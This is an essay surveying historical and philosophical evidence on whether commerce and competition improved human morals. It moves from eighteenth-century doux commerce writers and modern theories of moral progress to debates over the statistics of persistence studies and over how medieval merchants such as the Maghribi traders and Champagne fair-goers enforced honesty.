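# Historical evidence on whether competition and trade drove human moral progress

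## The claim that commerce softens manners, and how it can be tested

Doux commerce, French for "gentle commerce", is the thesis that trade softens manners and makes people more peaceful and honest. Philosophers and economists have argued over it since the eighteenth century, and some have extended it to claim that competition in general improved human morals. More recently, economists and historians have tried to test it against records of trade, persecution, slavery and war. These records include the slave trade as well as trade that bound strangers together.

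The best-known statement of the thesis is Book XX of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), titled *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce* in the 2024 edition. Montesquieu thought it almost a general rule that gentle morals and commerce occur together. He argued that traders bring home knowledge of how other nations live, and that people lose some of their prejudices when they compare customs. Trade also makes two nations depend on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. As he worded it, the rule runs in both directions, so commerce may make a place gentler, but a gentle place may also attract merchants.

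Montesquieu spends much of the same two chapters on reservations about commerce. He wrote that it corrupts pure morals even as it polishes barbarous ones. It unites nations but not individuals, and where people are moved only by the commercial spirit, they put a price on the smallest acts of humanity. In his view, trade gives people a sense of "exact justice", which rules out robbery but also discourages them from giving up their own interests for others. He observed that hospitality is rare in commercial countries and common among bandits.

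Montesquieu's political hopes for commerce also had limits. The philosopher Céline Spector, writing in an online dictionary of his thought, explains the role in those hopes of the bill of exchange, a paper instrument that let merchants, including persecuted Jews, move wealth out of a ruler's reach and so made plunder a bad policy for princes. But Montesquieu thought commerce could only keep a moderate state from sliding into despotism, not free one that was already despotic. His example was Russia, where trade needed currency exchange, which contradicted all of the country's laws.

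The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Enlightenment* (2023) notes that Montesquieu was an acknowledged source for the Scottish writers who took the idea further. In *Of Refinement in the Arts*, Hume attributed the softening of manners to industry and the arts as a whole, including trade. He argued that prosperous people flock to cities, join clubs and talk, and grow more humane "from the very habit of conversing together". He also argued that rulers learn that severity provokes rebellion, and that even wars become less cruel. As evidence, he asked whether anyone would feel safer in the hands of a Moor or a Tartar than in those of a French or English gentleman. His question is better evidence of what an eighteenth-century Scot assumed than of how people behaved.

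Adam Smith came closer to explaining how commerce could make people more honest. In his Glasgow lectures of the 1760s, which survive in a student's notes and are partly published by AdamSmithWorks as *Of Police*, he ranked the Dutch as the most faithful to their word in Europe, with the English well behind and the Scots behind them. He argued that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by merely appearing to cheat than he could gain from any single fraud, and he insisted that national character had nothing to do with the ranking. Nations negotiate with one another only two or three times a century, so their ambassadors can gain more from one fraud than they lose by the damage to their reputation. Smith thought ambassadors notably less honest than merchants for this reason.

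Smith also thought commerce did harm. He argued that repetitive work narrowed the mind, and that because a Birmingham boy of six or seven could earn threepence or sixpence a day, his parents sent him to work and neglected his schooling. He also believed that commercial peoples lost their courage, and used this to explain how a few thousand Highlanders could march into England in 1745.

### Hirschman's map of rival views

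In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982), the economist Albert Hirschman complained that eighteenth-century writers seldom explained how commerce was supposed to soften manners. The most detailed account he could find was in a handbook for merchants by Samuel Ricard, first printed in 1704. Ricard claimed that a trader avoids vice, or at least keeps up a decent appearance, for fear of damaging his credit.

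Confidence in the thesis faded in the nineteenth century. Hirschman's explanation is that the earlier expansion of commerce had also been violent, but mainly toward people in Africa, Asia and America. With the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, "the havoc came home" to Europe.

Hirschman grouped the views that followed by their criticism of market society. According to the self-destruction thesis, markets depend on habits of honesty and restraint inherited from older societies, and the pursuit of self-interest erodes those habits. The economist Fred Hirsch gave this view its modern form in 1976, writing of capitalism's "depleting moral legacy". According to the feudal-shackles thesis, commerce would have civilised people had it been stronger, but merchants deferred to aristocrats and left the old taste for military glory intact. Joseph Schumpeter explained imperialism this way during the First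 World War, and some twenty years later he argued for self-destruction as well. Finally, Hirschman included Louis Hartz, who thought the United States was worse off for having had no feudal past, because it lacked the diversity of ideas that a struggle against feudalism leaves behind.

Hirschman thought it very likely that the doux commerce and self-destruction theses are both true of the same society at the same time, so that markets deplete their moral basis while also renewing it. This view is sensible but hard to test, because almost any outcome fits it. It becomes testable once someone specifies when renewal should exceed depletion, and two distinctions help with that.

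### Trade, competition and three mechanisms

Trade is positive-sum, meaning that all parties can gain from it, and the partners need each other. In a passage that Spector quotes, Montesquieu writes that France and England need Poland and Russia to be rich, and that a state which ruins its neighbour usually weakens itself. The bond is strongest when groups are complementary, so that each supplies what the other lacks and loses if the other leaves.

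Competition is rivalry in which one party's gain of customers, land, power or survival harms another, and in the pure case it is zero-sum. Montesquieu also gave an example of competition in England's negotiations to shut France out of trade with Portugal. He described a trading nation so jealous that the prosperity of others would pain it more than its own would please it. In his notebooks he went further and called Europe the tyrant of the three other parts of the world with which it traded.

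Competition and trade often occur together. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman quotes, pointed out that rival businessmen compete for the customer's favour and so study the customer's wishes with great care. This rivalry rewards attention to others because the customer can refuse to buy. Two armies fighting over a province are also competing, but neither general gains much by finding out what the inhabitants want, because they cannot refuse.

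The other distinction concerns how either process could change morals. Ricard and Smith relied on incentives: people practise good conduct because it is profitable. Hume thought people learn, and their habits become values. People who talk, bargain and compare customs come to care about one another, or at least stop despising one another. Smith allowed for some of this when he remarked that a nation of merchants brings honesty "into fashion".

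Selection is the process by which variants that survive or get copied more often become common, whether or not anyone intends it. If a firm that weighs goods honestly grows while its rivals close, honest weighing spreads even if no shopkeeper has a change of heart. Cultural group selection is the same process among whole groups. Norms spread because the groups that hold them outcompete or absorb others, or because neighbours imitate them. Montesquieu came near to this idea. He wrote that commerce leaves places where it is oppressed and settles where it is left free, and that among modern nations wealth brings power. It would follow that states that treated merchants decently became more powerful than those that did not.

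The mechanisms matter because conduct that rests only on incentive ends when the incentive does. Smith's dealer and ambassador have the same human nature and differ only in how often they must deal with the same people. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim distrusted self-interest as a social bond for this reason, calling it "what is least constant in the world". Selection spreads whatever conduct wins, including cruelty where it wins. Values formed by trade, unlike incentives, should outlast it, perhaps by generations. The most telling evidence is therefore how people behaved after a trade route closed, or towards strangers they would never meet again.

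### What counts as moral progress

Moral progress is lasting improvement in how people treat others, such as less cruelty, wider moral concern and more honest dealing with strangers. It includes moral universalism, which means applying the same moral rules to strangers as to kin and neighbours. Wealth and good manners do not count by themselves. One virtue can also grow while another declines, as with Montesquieu's merchants, who become more exact in justice but less hospitable.

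Researchers cannot observe any of this directly across centuries, so they use indirect measures. Surveys ask people whether they think others can be trusted. The answers measure generalised trust, the expectation that strangers will deal honestly, which is a belief about others more than a sign of the respondent's own honesty. In games with money, participants can share a sum with an anonymous stranger or cheat for gain. Anonymity removes the worry about reputation, so generosity in these games comes closest to showing that a norm has become a value, although the stakes are usually small and the players know that someone is watching.

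Counts of riots and deaths are useful because they record what people did, but they capture only the worst conduct, and chroniclers kept better records in some towns than in others. Laws are convenient evidence because they have dates and texts, but a legislature may forbid a cruelty that people go on practising, or one that has already stopped being profitable.

### Instruments, persistence studies and faces in clouds

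Smith used counts of this sort himself. He told his students that Glasgow went years without a capital crime while Edinburgh had some every year, and he credited the difference to Glasgow having fewer servants who depended on the rich. He thought commerce freed common people from such dependence by offering them better wages. But the two cities differed in many other ways, and a town may attract merchants because it is already peaceful.

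One way around this difficulty is to use an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. Suppose that some coastal towns have a natural harbour and that others, otherwise alike, have none. Geography determined which towns have harbours, regardless of how the townspeople behaved. Suppose also that trade makes up 30 percentage points more of income in the harbour towns, and that they have six fewer riots a century. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the estimated effect of trade, which is two fewer riots a century for every ten points. This estimate is valid only if harbours affect riots through trade alone. A harbour may also bring navies, refugees and plague, and if any of these changes how townspeople treat one another, the estimate will wrongly include that effect. Statistics cannot fully settle whether this has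 happened, so researchers also need to know the history of the towns.

Persistence studies link an event centuries ago to later attitudes or behaviour in the same places or groups. Economists have used them to connect medieval pogroms with Nazi zealotry, and the slave trades with mistrust in Africa today. The method suits the doux commerce question because it can show whether a norm outlived the incentive behind it. Its results also look unusually strong. Researchers usually measure this strength with the t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which indicates how far the estimate could be off by chance. If there were no real effect, a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction would occur roughly one time in twenty. Persistence studies routinely report values of 4 or 5.

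The economist Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, suspected that much of this strength was an illusion. A hundred villages in one valley tend to have similar soil, dialects and church authorities, so they provide much less independent information than a hundred villages spread over a continent, yet the usual formula treats each one as independent. Kelly generated two unrelated maps of random noise in which neighbouring points had similar values, called one "historical" and the other "modern", and showed that the first could seem to have an overwhelming effect on the second. Kelly then replaced the historical variable with noise in 28 papers from four leading journals. For some variables with an apparent significance of one in a million, noise explained the modern outcome better in over a third of the trials.

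Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, used simulations to measure how severe the problem can be. When they compared two unrelated maps of 250 imaginary towns, 38 per cent of runs gave a t-statistic above 2 and 8 per cent gave one above 4. With such data, a t-statistic would have to reach about 4.4 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. They also re-estimated a leading regression from each of 30 published studies, allowing for both broad trends, such as the divide between northern and southern Italy, and the similarity of neighbouring places. Only two of the 30 effects remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. Conley and Kelly stress that this does not disprove any of the studies. The effects of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and researchers cannot tell which from the available data.

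Voth, one of the economists behind the pogrom study, questions the critique's validity in his survey *Persistence*. He concludes that persistence is real, but grants that misattribution and p-hacking (trying out analyses until one looks significant) are common. But Becker, Boll and Voth (2025), in *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions*, have since released software that tests and corrects for a severe form of the problem, so the need for such checks is no longer much in dispute.

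There is less agreement on how best to make the correction. The most common method allows for similarity between places up to a chosen distance. Lehner (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors*, found that the method understates the uncertainty when this distance is too wide as well as when it is too narrow, although researchers had long assumed that a wider distance was the cautious choice. The paper proposes a way to estimate the distance from the data.

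In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied simple checks for map trends to 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half. Designs that economists regard as credible for isolating causes, including instruments, did no better overall than plain regressions. Panels, which follow the same places over time, did better. After correction, their standard errors tended to fall, while those of single snapshots rose substantially. A t-statistic of 5 from one map of Europe or Africa therefore deserves less weight than a smaller one from towns observed before and after trade arrived.

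## Mutual gain and the widening of moral concern

The eighteenth-century writers mostly asked whether commerce changes how people behave. Two more recent arguments are about whom people think they should treat decently. The journalist Robert Wright credits the spread of moral universalism to mutual gain, while the philosopher Peter Singer credits it to reasoning. Both cover thousands of years, too long to study with an instrumental variable or a panel of towns, so testing them means looking for weak steps in each argument and for cases that do not fit.

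*Progress is not a zero-sum game* (Wright, 2006) calls a relation non-zero-sum when the parties can win or lose together, like doubles partners in tennis. Hunter-gatherers already had such relations, and new technology extended them to more people over larger areas. Farming brought chiefdoms that spanned several villages, writing brought cities, and the Silk Road connected the Chinese and Roman empires although no government ruled both. *Nonzero* (1999), which set out the theory, argued that a society must adopt new technologies and collect the joint gains they offer to stay strong. Wright added that this often shifts power within the society, because more people profit from the system and gain influence over it.

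The last, moral step in Wright's argument is that people become more tolerant of a stranger when they notice that the stranger's welfare rises and falls with their own. His half-joking reason for not wanting to bomb Japan is that "they built my car". He calls this "business-class morality" because he assumes that people who cross the Atlantic to make deals seldom express bigotry about those they deal with, though he admits he has not flown business class often enough to know.

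Wright does not treat any of this as guaranteed. People whose fortunes are linked can also lose together, and he accepts that his theory is compatible with inequality, exploitation and war. His view that joint gains have on balance exceeded joint losses is a judgement, not based on a count. People can also gain together without behaving decently. Two kingdoms that stop fighting each other in order to plunder a third can both gain, and may well become stronger.

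### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981) begins *The Expanding Circle* with the evolution of our ancestors' readiness to help kin, repay those who helped them and turn on cheats, perhaps along with a weaker loyalty to the whole group. Once people could talk, they could also ask each other for reasons. Singer imagines a woman who says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. The others will ask what the difference is, and they can't accept "it benefits me" as an answer. A warrior might say that he deserves extra nuts because he fights well. His reason may be self-serving, but it has the form of a rule, and that rule will count against him when his fighting skill declines.

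Singer compares reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight, because people who start reasoning cannot see where it will lead. Thomas Hobbes is said to have opened Euclid at a theorem he thought impossible and followed the proof back to axioms he could not reject. In ethics, people who accept that their own interests count no more than those of others in their group then face the question of whether their group's interests count more than those of outsiders. It is inconsistent to reject benefit to oneself as a justification but accept benefit to one's own society. Singer concludes that all similar interests deserve equal consideration, including those of any animal that can feel pleasure or pain.

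Trade plays no essential part in Singer's account. He doubts the economists' claim that self-interest in the marketplace produces the greatest good of all, and points out that anyone who recommends markets on that ground already values everyone's good. But contact between peoples can lead them to question their customs sooner. Singer retells Herodotus's story of the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and then asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, what would persuade them to burn the bodies instead. Both groups refused in horror. People who know such stories can no longer assume that their own customs are the only possible ones. Merchants carry home stories like this, as Montesquieu noted, but in Herodotus a conqueror brought the Greeks and Indians together. Singer also draws on Gunnar Myrdal, who in his 1944 study of American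 racism credited greater mobility, communication and public debate with exposing the conflicts in people's values.

Wright and Singer both use the ancient Greeks as an example. A gravestone from the mid-fifth century BC praises Pythion of Megara for killing seven men and breaking off spear points in their bodies, then says he brought "sorrow to no one among all men who dwell on earth". Plato later argued that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks or raze their houses, and should reserve such treatment for foreigners. Wright attributes this change to linked fortunes and Singer to reasoning, but the example does not support one explanation over the other.

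A change in French law is more informative. Many European states once confiscated property in their territory when its foreign owner died. France's revolutionary assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon later limited this protection to foreigners whose own countries gave the French the same right, and France dropped that condition in 1819. Singer treats reciprocity as an obstacle that reason overcame. The 1790 abolition does look principled, since the assembly asked for nothing in return. The motives for the 1819 change are less clear, because legislators may also have wanted to attract foreign money and Singer offers no evidence of their reasons.

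Singer's logic also has a weak step. He allows people to put their relatives first if they accept that others may do the same. A nationalist can hold, without contradiction, that everyone may likewise put their own country first. Singer would probably reply, as he does to egoism, that such a rule needs a further justification, which only its effects on everybody's interests can supply. But this would persuade only someone who already agrees to look for a justification that outsiders could accept, which is the point in dispute. Skill in reasoning also did not stop Aristotle from describing war as a just way of acquiring slaves. Singer expects long periods without progress, so such cases do not refute him, but this makes it hard to say what evidence would.

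### Those with nothing to offer

Mutual gain gives people a reason to value a partner for as long as the partner is useful. In Wright's view, morality "boils down to self-interest". Mutual gain gives people less reason to care about the very poor, who have little to sell; future people, who cannot do anything for those alive now; and animals, which supply a great deal but cannot withhold it. The philosopher Hanno Sauer writes in *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) that standard evolutionary explanations seem unable to account for moral concern that reaches beyond "strategically relevant cooperators".

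Wright could answer that people's fortunes can be linked without trade. He argued in 2006 that hatred abroad was becoming more dangerous to Americans because new technology made it easier for small groups to organise violence. Americans therefore had a selfish reason, he argued, to care whether distant strangers were content. This argument extends moral concern to people who can do harm, but not to hens or the unborn, who can do neither harm nor favours.

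Trade can even make matters worse for those who are not party to it. Shoppers and farmers both gain from cheap eggs, but the hens suffer. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought note in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Singer's theory explains better than Wright's why anyone objects to this, but it does not explain why the objection has had so little effect.

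### Circles that narrowed

In *The Narrowing Circle* (2012), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that the circle of moral concern has expanded at all. People in the ancient world felt bound by duties to gods, sacred animals and ancestors that hardly anyone in the West now takes seriously. When William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, its fundamental purpose was to pray for his soul, and he provided ten chaplains for the chapel. The college now says two prayers for him a year. Gwern objects that historians of progress count every expansion but dismiss the excluded beings as nonexistent, so their thesis assumes its own conclusion.

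This proves more in some cases than in others. If there are no gods, nobody is worse off when people stop honouring them. C. S. Lewis, whom Gwern quotes, made a similar point about witches. People who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have learned a fact, but have not necessarily become kinder. Broken promises to the dead are harder to dismiss, since the founder of New College existed and kept his side of the bargain.

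Prisoners are the most troubling example, because nobody doubts that they exist or can suffer. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, and questions whether long imprisonment is more humane than a measured flogging. The estimate is better evidence of present cruelty than of a decline in concern for prisoners, because Gwern has no comparable count for earlier centuries.

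Gwern also observes that the United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and suggests this may be because the country is now safe: no modern traitor could open it to invasion, as Benedict Arnold might have done by handing over West Point. Gwern expects that executions would resume if the country faced a real threat.

### Inclusive morality as a luxury

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell propose an explanation for this link between safety and mercy. They compare hostility to outsiders to the armour of some water fleas, which grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators as they develop, because armour slows them down and uses energy. In their theory, people who grow up among signs of threat, such as infectious disease, raids or competition with other groups for scarce resources, tend to develop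 a morality that excludes outsiders. A more inclusive morality can develop where those signs are weak or cooperation with outsiders is beneficial. Early humans would have needed both responses, since they fought their neighbours but also traded, intermarried and made alliances with them.

Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good. They expect it to spread and last only where people are fairly safe and prosperous, and to erode if danger returns or if leaders persuade people that it has. As evidence, they note that anti-slavery and animal-welfare reform roughly coincided with the productivity gains that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century, and that racism and xenophobia increase in severe downturns. These are correlations, and prosperity arrived together with literacy, printing and free expression, so it is hard to say which mattered most.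 Buchanan and Powell claim only that safety and prosperity are necessary; they are not sufficient, since rich and secure countries practise factory farming on a huge scale.

On this theory, trade and competition have opposite effects on moral concern for outsiders. Markets give strangers a reason to cooperate, and the wealth they create makes generosity easier, but a struggle between groups over scarce resources is one of the cues for exclusion. Even trade only makes inclusion possible. Buchanan and Powell think that most dealings with outsiders in the past were governed by strategic self-interest, which they distinguish from concern for outsiders for their own sake. They attribute the change in animal welfare to campaigners who showed films of animals suffering and publicised the scientific evidence that animals feel pain.

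### Whether the liberal trend points to moral truth

Another explanation of the same history is that people have been discovering what is right. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer defines liberalism broadly, as recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He finds attitudes moving this way on war, torture, slavery, racism, the status of women and dictatorship. He uses Steven Pinker's figures for the decline of violence, but focuses more on what people used to admire. For example, in 1804 the sitting vice-president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks. Huemer argues that emotions, genes and culture cannot explain why so many societies have changed in the same direction. He thinks liberalism is objectively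 correct, and that people have slowly come to recognise this by intuition, much as they come to know mathematical truths.

This inference works only if nothing else could produce such a trend, and Wright's mutual gain could. Jeroen Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019), offers other explanations, including converging technologies and economies, lessons learned from history, efforts to make beliefs consistent, and the usefulness of shared norms to globalising societies that need to cooperate. Nathan Cofnas attributes the trend to self-interest and its long-run effects, although Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that this account has a gap. If economic causes explain most of the trend, the trend is weak evidence of moral truth and could stop when those causes do.

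Huemer also overstates how uniform the trend is. In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Huemer's remark that it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. But conduct has moved the other way on at least one issue, the treatment of farm animals.

Hanson's reading of history is nearly the opposite of Huemer's. He thinks our forager ancestors first used norms mainly to suppress violent rivalry within the band. They called it "good" to share and help, and "evil" to conspire for power. But selection mostly rewarded skilful conspirators, so foragers became cleverer by pretending to serve the group while plotting with their allies. Later, war did most to shape farming societies, and capitalism industrial ones. Norms adapted to both, as religions came to support wars and people dropped moral objections to making money.

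If Hanson is right, harsh competition made people cleverer and societies stronger, and kindness was partly a defence against that competition. His account offers little support for the view that competition drove moral progress. One of his readers asked why psychopaths are so rare if "evil" is so adaptive. A possible answer is that a conspirator also needs allies, who must have some reason to trust him.

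Hanson is more worried about value drift, a gradual change in a society's values that can happen without anyone choosing it. He believes wealth and peace have weakened the selection that once kept cultures able to sustain themselves, and he would let capitalism run most of life to restore that selection. Buchanan and Powell think the same wealth and peace make moral progress possible. The two sides disagree about whether a value has to help a society survive to be worth keeping.

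MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that past moral progress is only a weak reason to expect people to eventually converge on the good. People with modern values will naturally find that history has moved towards those values. The movement may also have been an accident. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, prevailing values might be far more authoritarian. Liberal societies may instead have done better economically under industrial conditions, an advantage that need not last once AI has removed the economic value of human labour. Countries may also have conformed to one another to make trade easier and war less likely.

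MacAskill and Moorhouse add that many groups won better treatment by speaking up for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this. Digital minds might be able to, but their designers could make them never complain and even enjoy their servitude, though it would still be wrong.

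## How medieval merchants came to trust strangers

Two traders can both gain from a deal, but one may gain more by cheating. The Cambridge economists Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, describe this problem among merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could cut his costs by shipping goods to an agent in Palermo to sell for him. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, or run off with the goods, and the merchant was too far away to check. A merchant who expected to be cheated would not send the goods, and neither man would profit.

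### When honesty pays

An agent has a reason to be honest if cheating would lose him future business. Suppose he earns 1 from each honest deal, but can earn 3 once by cheating and nothing afterwards, because nobody deals with him again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives the next deal compared with this one. It is low if he is impatient, if deals are rare or if he is about to retire. Honest dealing is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which equals 1/(1 − d). This is at least as much as the 3 he would get by cheating when d is at least 2/3. For example, honest dealing is worth 10 if d is 0.9, but only 2 if d is 1/2, in which case he will cheat. Adam Smith's busy dealer has a d close to 1, while his ambassador's is close to 0.

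Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) proved in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* that honesty can also be profitable in a community whose members constantly change partners, as long as each trader knows how his next partner has behaved. In their model, the next merchant a cheat meets punishes him, and the others punish any merchant who fails to do so. If a cheat gains 3 and his victim loses 2, the required weight on the next deal is again 2/3.

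In the next version of the model, traders have no information about each other's past conduct. Two endless lines of traders walk past each other in opposite directions. Each trader deals once with everyone he passes, never meets them again, and never meets anyone who could have heard about him. An honest trader receives 1 and a cheat receives 3, but their future payoffs are the same. The value of d therefore no longer matters, so patient and impatient traders all cheat and nobody gains from trade.

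Keeping traders informed is difficult. A victim has little to gain by spending money to publicise a loss he cannot recover, and every trader would prefer to leave checking and boycotting to others. Economists have studied medieval merchants to find out how people overcame these problems.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt. Hundreds of their letters survived in the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left discarded papers that might contain the name of God. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that these traders formed a "coalition" whose members hired one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member.

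Greif argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing had reason to join such a boycott. A known cheat expects few offers from other merchants, so he has less to lose by cheating again. A merchant who understands this will prefer an agent with a clean record, even if he thinks the cheat's character is no worse. Each merchant therefore avoids the cheat because he expects the others to do the same.

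The letters show how badly a damaged reputation could hurt a trader. In Jerusalem, Abūn ben Sadaqa faced rumours that he had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that a merchant he had once worked with was ashamed to receive his letters, and that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". Greif (2012) reports in *The Maghribi traders* that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or finding associates. The boycott may therefore have ruined an innocent man.

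Edwards and Ogilvie argued that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work. They noted that Maghribi merchants could go to Jewish courts and also used Muslim ones, that Jewish officials could hand a debtor over to the Muslim authorities, and that soldiers sometimes forced debtors to pay. They also cited S. D. Goitein, a leading scholar of the Geniza, who found that informal cooperation between merchants usually accompanied one or more legal partnerships. In the 2012 version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce agreements. But they found that this web was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded, and that the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

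Greif replied that he had always acknowledged the courts, and that the dispute was over how much they kept agents honest. He found that the references in his critics' article led to at most four lawsuits between Maghribi merchants and their agents. In a collection of 745 documents, at most six court papers could concern such disputes. There are 13 legal cases about the estates of agents who died abroad, although such deaths would have been rarer than dealings between merchants and agents. Edwards and Ogilvie object that papers written in Arabic script for Muslim courts were less likely to end up in the Geniza. Greif answers that the Geniza contained many legal papers in both scripts, and that the merchants' letters would have mentioned frequent lawsuits against agents.

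The number of lawsuits cannot show whether merchants relied mainly on courts because, as Greif notes, a court that deters cheating also hears few cases. His evidence on contracts is stronger. About three-quarters of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which merchants served one another without pay and had very little legal protection. Merchants who relied mainly on courts would probably have chosen the available contracts that gave them more legal protection.

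A dispute from about 1040 suggests how the two kinds of pressure worked together. Ya'qūb, a merchant in Fustat, accused Yaḥyā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After several unsuccessful appeals to the court, Ya'qūb asked it to repeat his claim and threatened to make Yaḥyā's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west". Meanwhile, people who owed Yaḥyā money began to withhold it. Yaḥyā wrote that he wanted only to be cleared. The court seems to have mattered more for publicizing accusations than for its power to seize property. This supports Greif's view that reputation was important, but it does not establish that the group was as clearly bounded as his theory holds.

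### Judges at the Champagne fairs

The fairs of Champagne were too large for merchants to rely on gossip to know whom to trust. They took place six times a year in four towns, and in the thirteenth century they were the centre of European trade. Flemish and French merchants sold cloth there to Italians, who brought spices and luxuries. Many deals were promises to pay or deliver later, and by the time a merchant broke his promise, he might already have gone home.

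Milgrom and colleagues modeled a judge who could help keep traders honest even though he had no power to seize property. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has failed to pay an earlier judgment. A trader who is then cheated can complain only if he paid for this check. If the cheat refuses to pay the damages the judge awards, the judge records it, and nobody deals honestly with him again. Traders have a selfish reason to check, because checking preserves their right to complain, and victims have a reason to complain because they expect damages.

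The cost of the checks makes honesty harder to sustain. Suppose again that cheating yields 3, and that each check costs half the profit of an honest deal. Future deals are then worth 1/2 each, or (1/2) × d/(1 − d) in total. To deter cheating, this total must be at least 2, the extra profit from cheating, so d must be at least 4/5 instead of 2/3. If trade is frequent enough that d is 0.9, the system works even when cheating is seven times as profitable as honesty and each check takes a third of the profit.

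The judge might also be dishonest and threaten to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues showed that traders may refuse because they expect that paying once would bring the same demand forever. The judge then loses his fee and gains nothing. They found it harder to rule out bribes from actual cheats who want their records hidden.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that the historical fairs, unlike this model, had no private judges. The fair-wardens, who heard merchants' complaints, were officials of the count of Champagne. They first appear in the records in 1174, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use the count's ordinary courts, town courts and church courts, which competed for their business.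 One priory in Provins had jurisdiction over the autumn fair for only seven days, and its court customarily sat until midnight on the last day. Legal historians have also found no universal code of merchant law in medieval Europe.

The counts had their own incentive to treat merchants justly, since the fairs brought them large revenues. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on the road to Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation for them. He wrote that such an injury threatened "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs".

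Edwards and Ogilvie's most striking evidence comes from the period after Champagne passed to the French crown. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the fair of Lagny and sold their goods for the king's benefit. The crown was already arresting Italian merchants in France and releasing them for large payments. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9, and to 1,760 by about 1310. The collapse shows that a ruler could destroy a market by robbing the people who used it. It is weaker evidence about why merchants had previously been honest with one another, because war and plunder would have driven them away whatever the reason.

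The two accounts also overlap on why merchants paid their debts. The count's courts could seize only what was in Champagne, yet merchants who had left the county still paid before 1260. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that they did so because a defaulter would have had to avoid the fairs for ever and lose his future profits there. This is the same repeated-game condition, with a public court in place of a private judge. Milgrom and colleagues were probably right about why merchants paid but wrong about who ran the courts. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) go further and conclude that economic history does not support the view that private institutions successfully replaced public enforcement. The evidence from Champagne supports their conclusion, but the Maghribi evidence is less clear.

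### Towns that paid for their merchants

A boycott or a judge's record is useful only if traders can identify a person and learn about his past. Greif (2006), in *History Lessons*, asked how Europeans came to trade with people whose past conduct they didn't know, whom they didn't expect to meet again, and whom they couldn't report to others. His answer is the community responsibility system, which made a whole town liable for the debts of each of its merchants.

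Suppose a merchant from Florence failed to pay a merchant from London, and the Florentine court refused to compensate the Londoner. London's court could then seize the goods of any Florentines within its reach. Florence could avoid this only by giving up trade with London or making its own citizen pay, so it had a reason to judge fairly even if its judges favoured Florentines. In the condition above, d might be close to 0 for a merchant who visited London only once, but his town would be trading there for generations, so a lender needed to know only where the borrower came from.

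Greif (2002), in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, argued that this system operated throughout Europe in the late Middle Ages, and he has used the Champagne fairs as a leading example. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute the example. The wardens could ban a foreign town's merchants from the fairs over an unpaid debt, but there is no evidence that they did so to enforce merchants' contracts before about 1260, when the fairs had already flourished for eighty years. Even then, the wardens had to send at least three letters before threatening a ban. Foreign authorities often ignored these letters, and Florence once replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

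Edwards and Ogilvie add that the penalty did not fall on the debtor's community. In 1299 the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt of 1,600 livres to a merchant of Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's account and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, not those of Florence. This makes Champagne a poor example of merchant communities policing one another, but the threat still depended on collective liability, because London's merchants would have suffered for the mayor's decision.

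The system was morally mixed. It allowed strangers to trade, but only by making innocent people liable for their neighbours' debts, and it treated a foreigner as a representative of his town. Moral universalism would require judging him by his own conduct, as European law later did when it replaced communal liability with individual liability.

### Guilds and the closing of Venice

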